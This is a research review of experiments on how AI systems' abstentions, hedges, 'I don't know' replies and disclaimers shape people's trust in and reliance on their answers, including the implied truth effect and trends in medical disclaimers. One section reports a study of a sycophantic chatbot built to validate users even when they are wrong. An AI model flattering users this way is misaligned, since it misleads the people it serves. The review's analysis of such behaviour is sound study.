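76 × r + 42 × (1 − r)

This is higher than 69 only when r is above about 79%. Below that, people would do better without the suggestions. The same calculation for the wildlife photographs, using only those with no mention of deferral, gives a limit of about 63%. Both limits are rough, but they suggest that an AI can answer most of a set of hard questions correctly and still leave people worse off than if it had not answered them.

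Wrong suggestions can lower accuracy more than correct ones raise it, partly because people and AI systems tend to struggle with the same items. In the wildlife experiment, people who saw no prediction were correct about 66% of the time on photographs the AI got right, and 51% of the time on those it got wrong. Correct predictions could therefore help only with the 34% of judgements people would have got wrong, while wrong ones could mislead them on the 51% they would have got right. Correct predictions raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 8.7, but the two effects are almost equal as a share of the judgements each could have changed, at 15% and 17%.

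The same reasoning explains only part of the difference for the shoppers' phrases. Correct suggestions corrected about 23% of the judgements that would otherwise have been wrong, and wrong suggestions led people to make mistakes in about 39% of those that would otherwise have been right. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether people would have managed the same 69% by themselves.

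Papenmeier and colleagues also asked participants to rate the software. The version that abstained scored 5.89 out of 7 for performance, compared with 6.00 for the version with correct suggestions and 5.75 for the one with wrong suggestions. Ratings of competence and trustworthiness did not differ significantly either. The researchers conclude that abstaining need not harm a system's credibility.

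However, being wrong about every ambiguous phrase didn't harm the software's credibility either. Participants never learned the right answers, and 56% of those who saw wrong suggestions said the software had not influenced them, although that group's accuracy was far lower. The ratings may therefore have been equal mainly because people couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. With only about 36 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest loss of trust. Abstention did bother the participants studied by Nahar and colleagues, who were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones.

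### The user's own "I don't know"

When an AI abstains, the user can also decline to answer. A doctor can order another test, and a patient can wait and ask a pharmacist. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people rarely decline to answer when an AI offers an answer.

In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always say they didn't know. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong, so that following it could not count as sensible reliance on a good adviser. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

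Access to the AI also made people less accurate and more confident. Across the groups with no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. One experiment measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 in these groups without AI and 76 with it. Some people must have given up correct answers they would have reached on their own.

Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost anything for declining. When the researchers repeated these terms before every question, people without AI declined 41% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People who could consult the AI declined 8% of the time and were right 16% of the time. Over six questions, these rates amount to an average loss of about 3 cents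 without AI and 36 cents with it. The incentive did lead people to consult the AI less.

The advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries do in some search engines. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

The AI in these experiments was built to answer, so the results don't show what happens when an AI itself abstains. They do suggest that withholding a bad answer could both prevent an error and leave people free to notice that they don't know either. But this AI was also far worse than most, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually right. It would be reasonable for an AI that is usually right to decline less often.

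### Asking again or asking elsewhere

In most experiments, participants can't argue when an AI gives no answer or take their question to another program, but people at work can. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes AVA, an AI research assistant that answers policy questions from a library of World Bank reports. When the reports don't support an answer, AVA replies "I don't know", gives a short reason and suggests other ways to ask. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part in the study, and the researchers interviewed 20 of them.

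Most interviewees welcomed AVA's admissions of ignorance. One said, "It does not fabricate, that's the credibility of AVA." Some rephrased the question until they got a result. But one called the reply "so rude" and wanted AVA to suggest a related question instead, and another said that if it kept saying "I don't know", "I'm just going to go and use Google." The interviewees had agreed to a follow-up, and nearly three-quarters of all AVA's users never returned for a second session, so typical users may have been less enthusiastic.

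One interviewee found "I don't know" useful as a sign of a gap in the research, but that reading can be badly wrong. AVA declined 40% to 70% of queries when its library held only about 50 reports, and fewer than 10% after the library grew to more than 4,000. Most of the early refusals were probably due to gaps in the library rather than in the research, so treating them as a lack of evidence would have been a mistake.

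Some interviewees took questions AVA couldn't answer to other AI tools, such as the search assistant Perplexity. This is a further problem for the assumption that people who get no answer decide as if there were no AI. They may immediately ask a less cautious system instead, and if it gives them a fluent wrong answer, the first system's decision not to answer won't have protected them.

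## Whether admissions raise trust in the answers given without doubt

An AI's admission of ignorance might do the most harm by making people trust its other answers too much. Someone who hears "I don't know" from a chatbot about a herbal remedy may then believe its plain answer about ibuprofen more than that answer deserves. In two experiments from 2026, an AI left some questions unanswered. Nahar and colleagues asked people how accurate the remaining answers seemed, and Wolczynski and colleagues recorded whether people followed them.

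### Refusals and accuracy ratings

Nahar and colleagues showed 599 American adults 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each with a reply from an unnamed AI system. Some people got an answer to every question. Others got two or four refusals, worded "I'm unable to answer that question", and about half of these people also saw a reason, such as conflicting information found by the system. People rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5 and guessed how confident the AI was in it.

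Refusals had no detectable effect on either rating of the answers. Perceived accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups (F(4,594) = 0.42, p = .791). If refusals had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 79% of the time. True answers scored about 0.8 points higher than false ones, and refusals did not significantly change that gap. People thought the AI was less confident when it refused, but they seem to have applied this judgment only to the question it refused.

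Nahar and colleagues conclude that "users do not automatically recognize caution as discernment", but the AI's refusals in their study did not reflect discernment. The researchers rotated the refusals among the questions, and half the answers given were false in every group (9 of 18 with no refusals, 8 of 16 with two and 7 of 14 with four). The refusals therefore justified no extra trust by the earned-rise benchmark, which compares an adviser's accuracy with and without its abstentions, and people who left their ratings unchanged were responding correctly.

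Participants may have been right for the wrong reasons, since the refusals gave them little idea of how the AI chose which questions to skip. Someone who assumed that it withheld only wrong answers would have expected the rest to be more accurate. If an AI would get 9 of 18 questions right, withholding two wrong answers raises its accuracy to 56% (9 of 16), and withholding four raises it to 64% (9 of 14). The study was probably large enough to detect the 14-point rise, which is equivalent to roughly half a point on the five-point scale, but it could more easily have missed the 6-point rise.

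The random order of the questions would also have weakened any effect. An answer is equally likely to come before, between or after two randomly placed refusals, so people in the two-refusal groups rated about a third of the answers before seeing any refusal. With four refusals, they rated about a fifth. Nahar and colleagues say the random order kept them from testing whether a refusal changed how people judged the next answers. An experiment that put all the refusals early would be a better test.

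People could also judge some answers for themselves, as the gap between their ratings of true and false ones shows. Any boost from apparent honesty might be larger on questions they know nothing about, because they have little else to go on. They also only gave ratings, so they had nothing to lose by believing a false answer.

The other ratings don't suggest that people admired the AI for its honesty. People rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 out of 5, well below their satisfaction with false answers. When the AI gave a reason, satisfaction rose to 1.9 with two refusals but did not change significantly with four. Overall opinions of the AI were about the same in every group, much as Papenmeier and colleagues found with software that labelled shoppers' phrases.

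People who strongly prefer definite answers to uncertainty did react to the refusals, rating the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. A company that made its chatbot answer everything to please these users would expose them to more false answers, which they are less likely than other people to notice.

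### Abstention and later advice

The finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues measured behaviour. Its 455 participants made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. For one group, the AI abstained on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth, while for the other it always gave advice. In both groups, the AI recommended an option other than the participant's first choice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

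| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The columns compare different people, not the same people before and after an abstention. The effect of abstention differed significantly between experts and everyone else, but the 5-point drop among everyone else was not significant by itself. If experts made up the same share of both columns, overall acceptance was about 64% in each, so an average would not show the difference between experts and everyone else.

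"Expert" here means only that people rated their own financial skills highly. Participants' performance on the decisions before seeing advice did not predict how abstention affected them.

Most of the gap between the two groups of experts came from a decline in how often the group that always got advice accepted it. When experts' first answers were wrong, those who always got advice switched 57% of the time early in the experiment and 41% later. Those whose AI abstained switched 61% of the time before the first abstention and 67% afterwards. Only the later gap between the groups was statistically significant. If abstaining had made the AI seem more honest, one would expect a clear rise in acceptance after the first abstention, but the rise was only six percentage points.

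### Less work or more credibility

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to workload, arguing that confident people tire of comparing the AI's advice with their own judgement and that a few decisions without advice give them a rest. This fits the experts' reports of less mental effort with the abstaining AI. Wolczynski and colleagues also cite research in which radiologists in two of three hospital departments stopped using AI advice because it took too much work to evaluate.

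This explanation has only modest support. In the researchers' statistical model, lower effort accounts for 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance among experts, out of a total difference of about 15. The researchers found almost no other effect of abstention, but they assumed that any such effect was the same for experts and everyone else. Since the two groups reacted in opposite directions, two real effects could have cancelled out. Participants also reported their effort only at the end, so those who had accepted the advice may have remembered the task as easier.

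Experts followed the advice more often, but apparently not because abstaining made it more credible. The study measured trust by asking participants to rate their confidence in each recommendation from 0 to 100. Abstention did not significantly raise experts' ratings relative to everyone else's (a difference of 2.8 points, p = .489), though with only 115 experts, the study could have missed a small rise.

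The instructions make the result harder to interpret. People in the abstention group read that the AI would give recommendations when its input was "judged to be beneficial", while the others read that it would advise on every decision. Anyone who believed the first statement had a good reason to accept more of the advice, because it had supposedly passed a check. In fact the AI abstained at random, so its abstentions did not make the remaining advice more reliable.

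Wolczynski and colleagues argue that the instructions alone did not cause the effect, because experts in both groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention. But the experts made few decisions before that point, so the true difference between the groups could plausibly have been anything from large and negative to larger than the difference after it. The instructions may therefore have had an effect that the study was too small to detect.

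The AI also never admitted ignorance to the participants. When it abstained, they saw "No advice available", which the instructions presented as a deliberate policy of giving advice only when it would help. A chatbot that says "I don't know" reveals a gap in its knowledge, which might make it seem less competent. Wolczynski and colleagues say that people could react differently to an AI that attributed its abstentions to uncertainty.

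The comparison group raises another difficulty. On the two decisions where the other AI would have abstained, the AI that always advised recommended a different good option even to people who had already chosen well. This needless disagreement might have annoyed experts and made them less willing to accept later advice. The researchers found that experts who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept later advice, which counts against this explanation. A third group, with an AI that confirmed good choices, would be a more convincing check.

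### When all the advice is right

Every recommendation in the finance experiment was correct, so abstention did not justify more trust in the advice. But the experts who always got advice relied on it too little, following it only 41% of the time when their first answer was wrong. Abstention brought the experts' behaviour closer to what the advice deserved, though for a reason unrelated to the advice's quality.

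Accepting advice also could never make an answer worse, because each decision had two good options and every recommendation the AI made was one of them. Experts' final answers were more accurate when the AI sometimes abstained, but they may have become more willing to accept anything it recommended rather than better at judging its advice.

Suppose the AI had been right 80% of the time and abstention had made experts 15 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. For every 100 recommendations, they would have followed about 12 more right ones and 3 more wrong ones. This might still have improved their decisions overall if their own judgement was poor, but it would have increased overreliance. The experiment can't show whether this would happen, because it contained no wrong advice.

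### The implied truth effect

Research on misinformation does include false statements without warnings. Fact-checkers mark some false headlines on social media but can't check them all. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed that marking some false headlines can make people believe the unmarked ones more, including those that are false.

When fact-checkers mark some false headlines, the unmarked ones are more likely to be true. Suppose 50 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers mark 25 of those. Of the 75 unmarked headlines, 50 are true, so an unmarked headline has a 67% chance of being true instead of 50%. The same calculation applies to an AI that would get 50 of 100 answers wrong but withholds 25 of those. Readers can reasonably believe unmarked headlines more, but they will then also believe the 25 unmarked false ones more.

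In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated 24 headlines, half of them false. Some people saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of the marked headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. Perceived accuracy rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for unmarked false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for unmarked true ones. The rise was about a third the size of the fall.

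These proportions match the arithmetic above, since 12 of the 18 unmarked headlines were true. Someone with no other way to judge the headlines should have become 17 points more confident in the unmarked ones, but the ratings rose by only about one point in 100. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the scale did not measure probability and people had their own opinions about the news. Still, people showed no sign of overreacting on average. Many may not have noticed the warnings.

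In the second experiment, 1,568 people said whether they would share each of 32 headlines, half of which were false. One group saw a bold red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and another group also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones.

| | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would share false headlines with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| Would share false headlines without one | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
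| Would share true headlines without one | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| Unstamped headlines that were true | 50% | 80% | 50% |

When only false headlines had stamps, the lack of a stamp was evidence that a headline was true, and people shared unstamped headlines more. Stamping true headlines as well removed that evidence, and the increase disappeared. In a follow-up question, 38% of the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps said they thought unstamped headlines had been checked and verified, compared with 16% of the group that saw both stamps.

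This is good evidence that people were reasoning about what a missing stamp meant. If the stamps had simply made everything on the page seem more trustworthy, adding more of them should not have removed the effect. It also suggests that a chatbot could limit the problem by marking the answers it had checked against a reliable source as well as the ones it doubted, so that users would not assume it had checked the unmarked answers.

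But reasonable inferences can still do harm. The "FALSE" stamp reduced willingness to share stamped false headlines by 13.7 points and raised willingness to share unstamped ones by 6.4. At those rates, stamps reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if fact-checkers catch more than about 32% of them (6.4 / (13.7 + 6.4)). Pennycook and colleagues also put the threshold at about a third.

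That limit assumes that people react just as strongly to a missing stamp when stamps are rare, but they shouldn't. If fact-checkers marked only 10 of the 500 false headlines in a set of 1,000, 50.5% of the unmarked ones would be true, so a sensible reader would trust them barely more than before. The danger is greatest when people think that fact-checkers, or a chatbot, catch far more errors than they do.

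### Later evidence and the difference from chatbots

Martel and Rand (2023) conclude in their review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, that warning labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread, by an amount that depends on the labels' design and the content they mark. The labels' effect on unmarked content is less certain.

Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, found no sign of an implied truth effect. They showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. In two of the three experimental groups, four of the false posts had a comment from another user correcting them. These comments did not significantly affect belief in the other posts, true or false.

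This is a weak test, though. The corrections lowered belief in the posts they were attached to by only 0.01 to 0.16 points on a four-point scale. An effect on uncorrected posts a third as large, as in the earlier experiments, would usually be smaller than the margin of error of about 0.07 points. People also have less reason to draw conclusions from a missing user comment than from a missing stamp, because nobody expects other users to check every post.

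Data from real platforms can't always settle the question. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) studied a system on the social network X that lets users write notes on misleading posts. The study measured effects only on posts with notes, so it could not test whether posts without notes became more believable.

Warnings can also make people more suspicious in general. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, cites work by Hoes and colleagues in which measures against misinformation reduced belief in false information but also made people doubt authentic information more. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, people who sometimes saw "I'm not sure" also became warier of wrong answers given without a hedge.

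A fact-checker's warning about one publisher's headline is not evidence about another publisher's honesty or ability, whereas a chatbot's "I don't know" comes from the same source as its other answers. Users may conclude from it that the chatbot screens out its bad answers, that it is honest, or that it doesn't know very much. The first two conclusions would raise trust in the other answers, and the third would lower it. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues could have drawn all three conclusions, with the effects cancelling out, though the ratings provide no direct evidence of this.

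An AI tool that checks other people's writing is closer to a fact-checker. In *Iffy-Or-Not*, Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025) describe a browser extension that highlights faulty reasoning in online comments. The underlying model was about 84% accurate at detecting faulty reasoning, so it would miss some. They raise a possible concern, the implied truth effect, in which readers who assume the tool has checked everything may take a comment without highlights as sound. But with only 18 people in their study, they could not measure how often this happens.

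### Alarms and their absence

Engineers have studied a similar problem with alarms. In the early 2000s, Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, as when a nurse goes to a patient because a heart monitor beeps. Reliance means not acting when there is no alarm, as when the nurse stays at the desk because the monitor is quiet. The term has a broader meaning in research on advice.

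A hedge or an "I don't know" is like an alarm. A hedge on a right answer is a false alarm, and an unhedged wrong answer is a miss. The chatbot in the earlier example, which hedges 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 14 of its 80 right ones, would produce 14 false alarms and 8 misses. A user might take the hedges seriously and still check the unhedged answers, or ignore the hedges and believe the unhedged answers too.

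Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens reported in 2006 that, in simulated drone flights, false alarms mainly made people slower to respond to alarms, while misses mainly made them watch more closely when there was no alarm. If chatbot users behave the same way, needless hedges would lead them to ignore hedges, and confident errors would lead them to check answers given without a hedge.

Compliance and reliance are not fully independent. In a 2007 experiment, Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley found that a system prone to false alarms reduced both, while one prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance. This suggests that if a chatbot hedges too many right answers, users could also lose trust in its plain answers. The implied truth effect predicts the opposite, that hedging some answers will make the others more believable. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether users find out that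 the hedged answers were right.

Wolczynski and colleagues use a different comparison with alarms, in which the alarm is the advice itself and an abstention is one alarm fewer. They cite research on "alert fatigue", in which clinicians who get too many recommendations from medical software start to ignore them. Users would then attend more to the answers of a chatbot that abstained more often, even if it abstained at random. This fits the results for the self-rated experts but not for everyone else, who reported no relief when the AI gave less advice.

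Operators in alarm experiments usually see many false alarms and misses and can learn from them. The participants in the finance experiment never found out whether the AI was right, and neither do many people who ask a chatbot about health or money. Their reaction to an answer given without doubt therefore depends on what they assume about the AI.

### Wrong answers that carry no hedge

Some hedging experiments measured how often people accepted unhedged wrong answers, and they found no consistent increase. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, people accepted slightly more unhedged wrong moves when the hedges reflected the AI's own uncertainty, and fewer when the hedges appeared only on wrong moves. Either change could be due to chance.

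Shading individual words may have a stronger effect. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, shading raised agreement with both right and wrong replies. This could be an implied truth effect, in which readers took the unshaded words as verified. A single confidence figure and a diagram of the reasoning made people less sure of their own final answers, while shading did not, which also fits this explanation. But participants were not asked what they thought unshaded words meant, and shading may have just made the replies look more carefully produced.

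People say most clearly in interviews that admitting ignorance makes an AI more believable, as in the remark about the credibility of AVA, the World Bank research assistant. Karnatak and colleagues found that for important work such as drafting policy, interviewees generally preferred "I don't know" to a speculative answer. Their trust may be largely deserved, since AVA declines to answer when its library doesn't support an answer. But we can't tell from the interviews whether these people checked AVA's other answers less carefully, or whether those answers were right.

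### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would vary how closely an AI's abstentions match its errors and measure how often people accept the wrong answers it gives without doubt. Suppose an AI has answers to 40 questions, 28 right and 12 wrong. One group of participants sees all 40, while three other groups see the AI withhold ten answers.

| Answers withheld | Right and wrong answers shown | Accuracy of answers shown | Earned change in trust |
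|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 right, 12 wrong | 70% | – |
| 7 right, 3 wrong | 21 right, 9 wrong | 70% | none |
| 2 right, 8 wrong | 26 right, 4 wrong | 87% | up 17 points |
| 10 right | 18 right, 12 wrong | 60% | down 10 points |

The researchers would compare how often people accept the AI's answers on only the 18 questions that it answers identically for every group, 14 correctly and 4 incorrectly. Otherwise, the group whose AI withheld eight wrong answers would see a different mix of errors, which might be more convincing. Participants would answer each question themselves before seeing the AI's answer. Several abstentions would come early, so that people saw some before judging most of the shared questions.

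If apparent honesty raises trust, people should accept more of the shared answers whenever the AI abstains, even if it withholds only right answers. If people instead judge abstentions by how informative they are, they should accept more only when the AI withholds mostly errors. They would then probably also accept more of the four wrong answers, because nothing distinguishes these from the right ones. Researchers would have to weigh this harm from justified trust against the benefit of people never seeing the other eight errors.

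Participants who couldn't judge the answers and weren't told how the AI chose which ones to withhold would have no reason to react differently to random and well-chosen abstentions. The researchers could therefore truthfully explain the rule to some participants and show others the right answers as they went along. Comparing these participants with a group that got neither would show what users assume about an "I don't know" when they have no other information.

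Another group could test the workload explanation. Its members would be told that the program was offline and would answer ten questions without AI. They would get the same rest from evaluating advice but hear no admission of ignorance. If self-rated experts in this group also became more willing to accept advice, the rest would be enough to explain the increase.

Such an experiment would need about 1,600 judgements of wrong answers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in how often people accept wrong answers. If each person judged four wrong answers, that would mean at least 400 people per group, and more in practice because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

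## General warnings that the AI can be wrong

A man with high blood pressure who sees the same general warning under every answer can't use it to decide which answers to check. As a confidence signal, the warning has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, meaning it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

A general warning can change how much a user trusts the chatbot as a whole. Losing some trust makes their opinion of it more accurate if that opinion was too high, but less accurate if it was already too low. Their trust could also go up if they take the warning as a sign of honesty.

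### When readers already know something

Putting the same warning on every answer can help people tell true answers from false ones if it makes them use knowledge they already have. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 Americans to rate the accuracy of 18 chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Six were true, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained glaring ones. In one example, a colour was white in the true answer, a "pale violet hue" in the subtly false one, and neon green and kept secret by space agencies in the glaringly false one. About half the participants saw the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" on every answer.

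| | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Recognised as false, no warning | Recognised as false, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtly false answers | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Glaringly false answers | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning significantly lowered the ratings of both kinds of false answer and left those of true answers unchanged. Since its wording was always the same, readers must have told the true answers from the false ones themselves. Nahar and colleagues note that motivating people more helps them spot errors only if they also have the ability or knowledge to do so, and that their participants may have been better at it than most. Anyone can doubt an answer like "neon green", but a patient who doesn't know how ibuprofen affects blood pressure has little basis for doubting a false answer about it, even if the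 warning makes them suspicious.

The gain was also modest. If 20 of 100 answers were false, half subtly and half glaringly, these figures imply that the warning would help a reader recognise one or two more of the false ones. The warning had no significant effect on how often people liked or shared false answers.

An experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measured reliance instead of ratings. 400 crowd workers answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and counted the objects in two pictures. They answered each question before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for about half the advice to be bad. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

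On the logic questions, when the AI was right and people initially disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 71% of the time with the reminder and 66% without it. When the AI was wrong, they switched 44% of the time with the reminder and 56% without it. The ratio of good switches to bad ones was significantly higher with the reminder (1.62, compared with 1.17), but people's final accuracy did not improve significantly.

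On the counting task, the reminder seems to have made people more cautious about all the advice. When the advice was better than their own estimate, they adopted it almost completely in 39% of cases, compared with 47% without the reminder; when it wasn't, they did so in 21% of cases, compared with 32%. The ratio between the two rates did not improve significantly. The study also tested two other changes to the advice, so the one clear success (p = .04) could be due to chance. Each person saw only four pieces of advice, and the researchers doubt that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore a warning they see all the time.

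### Warning people about flattery

A warning can also describe the kind of mistake to expect. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

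One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the whole conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third also said that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. The two fuller labels lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. If ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.18 would put the average person who saw the label at about the 43rd percentile of those who saw none. People who saw these fuller labels also rated the chatbot slightly less objective and said they were a little less likely to use it again, but they felt just as understood and validated by it.

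The labels did not significantly reduce people's belief that they had been in the right, or increase their willingness to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through feelings that a warning doesn't affect, or that people believe the warning but think it applies to others.

Their title is somewhat stronger than the results. With the fuller labels, belief in being right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than the statistically significant drop of 0.11 in trust in performance. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, and that they would conclude there was no meaningful benefit only if the whole margin of error lay below that limit. For belief in being right, the margins reached 0.19 and 0.20, so the result is inconclusive by their own rule. The evidence that there was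 no meaningful benefit is firmer for willingness to make amends, where the most severe label had an effect of almost exactly zero and the margin stayed under the limit.

This warning was more informative than a standard disclaimer because it told people to be suspicious when the chatbot agreed with them. But this chatbot always took the user's side, so following that advice would have meant doubting the whole conversation. Such a warning might help people more with a chatbot that agreed only some of the time.

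### When a warning sounds honest

A disclaimer might instead make an AI more convincing. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) claims in its subtitle that AI disclaimers "create overconfidence in high-stakes decisions". In the study, 52 people, mostly young and highly educated, rated short passages of advice about finance, medicine or AI. Each passage had no disclaimer, one in small type at the end, one in bold at the end, or a banner at the top. Half the passages also used persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend". Participants gave 378 sets of ratings, scoring from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the passage, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

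The average influence of the disclaimer was 3.24 for AI, 3.27 for finance and 3.23 for medicine. Among the AI passages, those with banners scored 3.11 and those with no disclaimer scored 3.12. Todkar takes this as a sign of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message that always appears in the same place.

The second figure casts doubt on the whole measure, because when a passage had no disclaimer, people still rated the disclaimer's influence about as high as when it had a banner. They may have been thinking of disclaimers on other passages, or just picking a number near the middle of the scale. Either way, the similar scores for AI, finance and medicine are weak evidence that disclaimers work equally well in each. Each type of disclaimer also received only about 38 ratings on the AI passages, too few to detect a difference of less than about half a point. Todkar did not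 track where people looked or how long they read, so the study can't show whether they noticed the banners.

The evidence for overconfidence is weaker still. To show that disclaimers create it, a study would need to find that people trust advice more with a disclaimer than without one, and that their trust exceeds the accuracy of the advice. Todkar collected 99 ratings of passages without a disclaimer but does not report whether people trusted these more or less than the rest. The study also included no advice known to be wrong. People trusted the medical passages most (4.15, against 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for AI), but that is a difference between topics, not between passages with and without a disclaimer. The comparison between AI and the other topics is also less direct than it sounds, because the disclaimer on the AI passages described them as "general information about AI systems"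 and GPT-4 had helped to draft the passages on all three topics.

The idea of a trap comes mainly from what participants wrote afterwards. Some took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one wrote that the disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI by making it seem aware of its limits. Todkar doesn't say how many reacted this way. Users of AVA, the World Bank research assistant, said something similar about its "I don't know", but AVA's admissions, unlike the disclaimers, depended on the question. Todkar's study makes it plausible that some people trust an AI more because of a disclaimer, but it doesn't show that disclaimers raise trust on average.

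Older research on automation offers better evidence that talking about errors can raise trust, though under narrower conditions. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

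Ordinary small print lacks two of those conditions. The students had watched the aid fail, so the explanation may mainly have preserved trust they would otherwise have lost. They also learned a reason for the errors, which can make a mistake look like a known quirk rather than a sign of general incompetence. A bare statement that a chatbot can make mistakes gives no reason for them. A closer parallel would be a chatbot that explained, after a visible mistake, that it sometimes confuses drugs with similar names. A user might be reassured and go back to trusting the chatbot on everything, but could also use the explanation to decide which drug answers to check.

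### How often chatbots add medical disclaimers

One much-cited count suggests that AI models have nearly stopped including disclaimers in medical answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put each of 500 common health questions three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. Questions about drug safety and interactions, like the man's question about ibuprofen, got disclaimers in 2.5% of answers across all years.

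The decline is probably real but less smooth than those averages make it look. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. For questions about medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 1.05% doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers on 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images, and a simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%.

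The definition of a disclaimer matters even more. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted both. They sent 227 real patients' questions about undiagnosed symptoms to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional. Fewer than 1% had neither a disclaimer nor a referral. Models may therefore have largely stopped saying "I'm not a doctor" while still telling people to see one.

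Other counts vary enormously:

- *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, from August 2026, found disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about back pain but only 28% of answers about images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 100% to zero.
- *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, from June 2026, found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. In the count by Sharma and colleagues, late versions of GPT-4o had rates as low as 1% or 2% on chest X-rays.
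- *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, from 2025, found that GPT-4o's rate of cautionary statements about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness, ranged from 1.3% to around 70% depending on the prompt.

How often chatbots warn their users varies, and a trend is convincing only if the researchers put the same questions to every model, as Sharma and colleagues did. Their count covers only the text of the replies, which they obtained through a programming interface, so it leaves out any small print that a chatbot's website may show under the window.

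A referral is probably more useful than a disclaimer, because it directs people to another source. Evidence on how disclaimers affect patients is mixed. Reis and colleagues cite *Always Check Important Information!* (Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025) as suggesting that disclaimers alone may do little to change what people think or do. They also cite an experiment by Bickmore and colleagues in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional.

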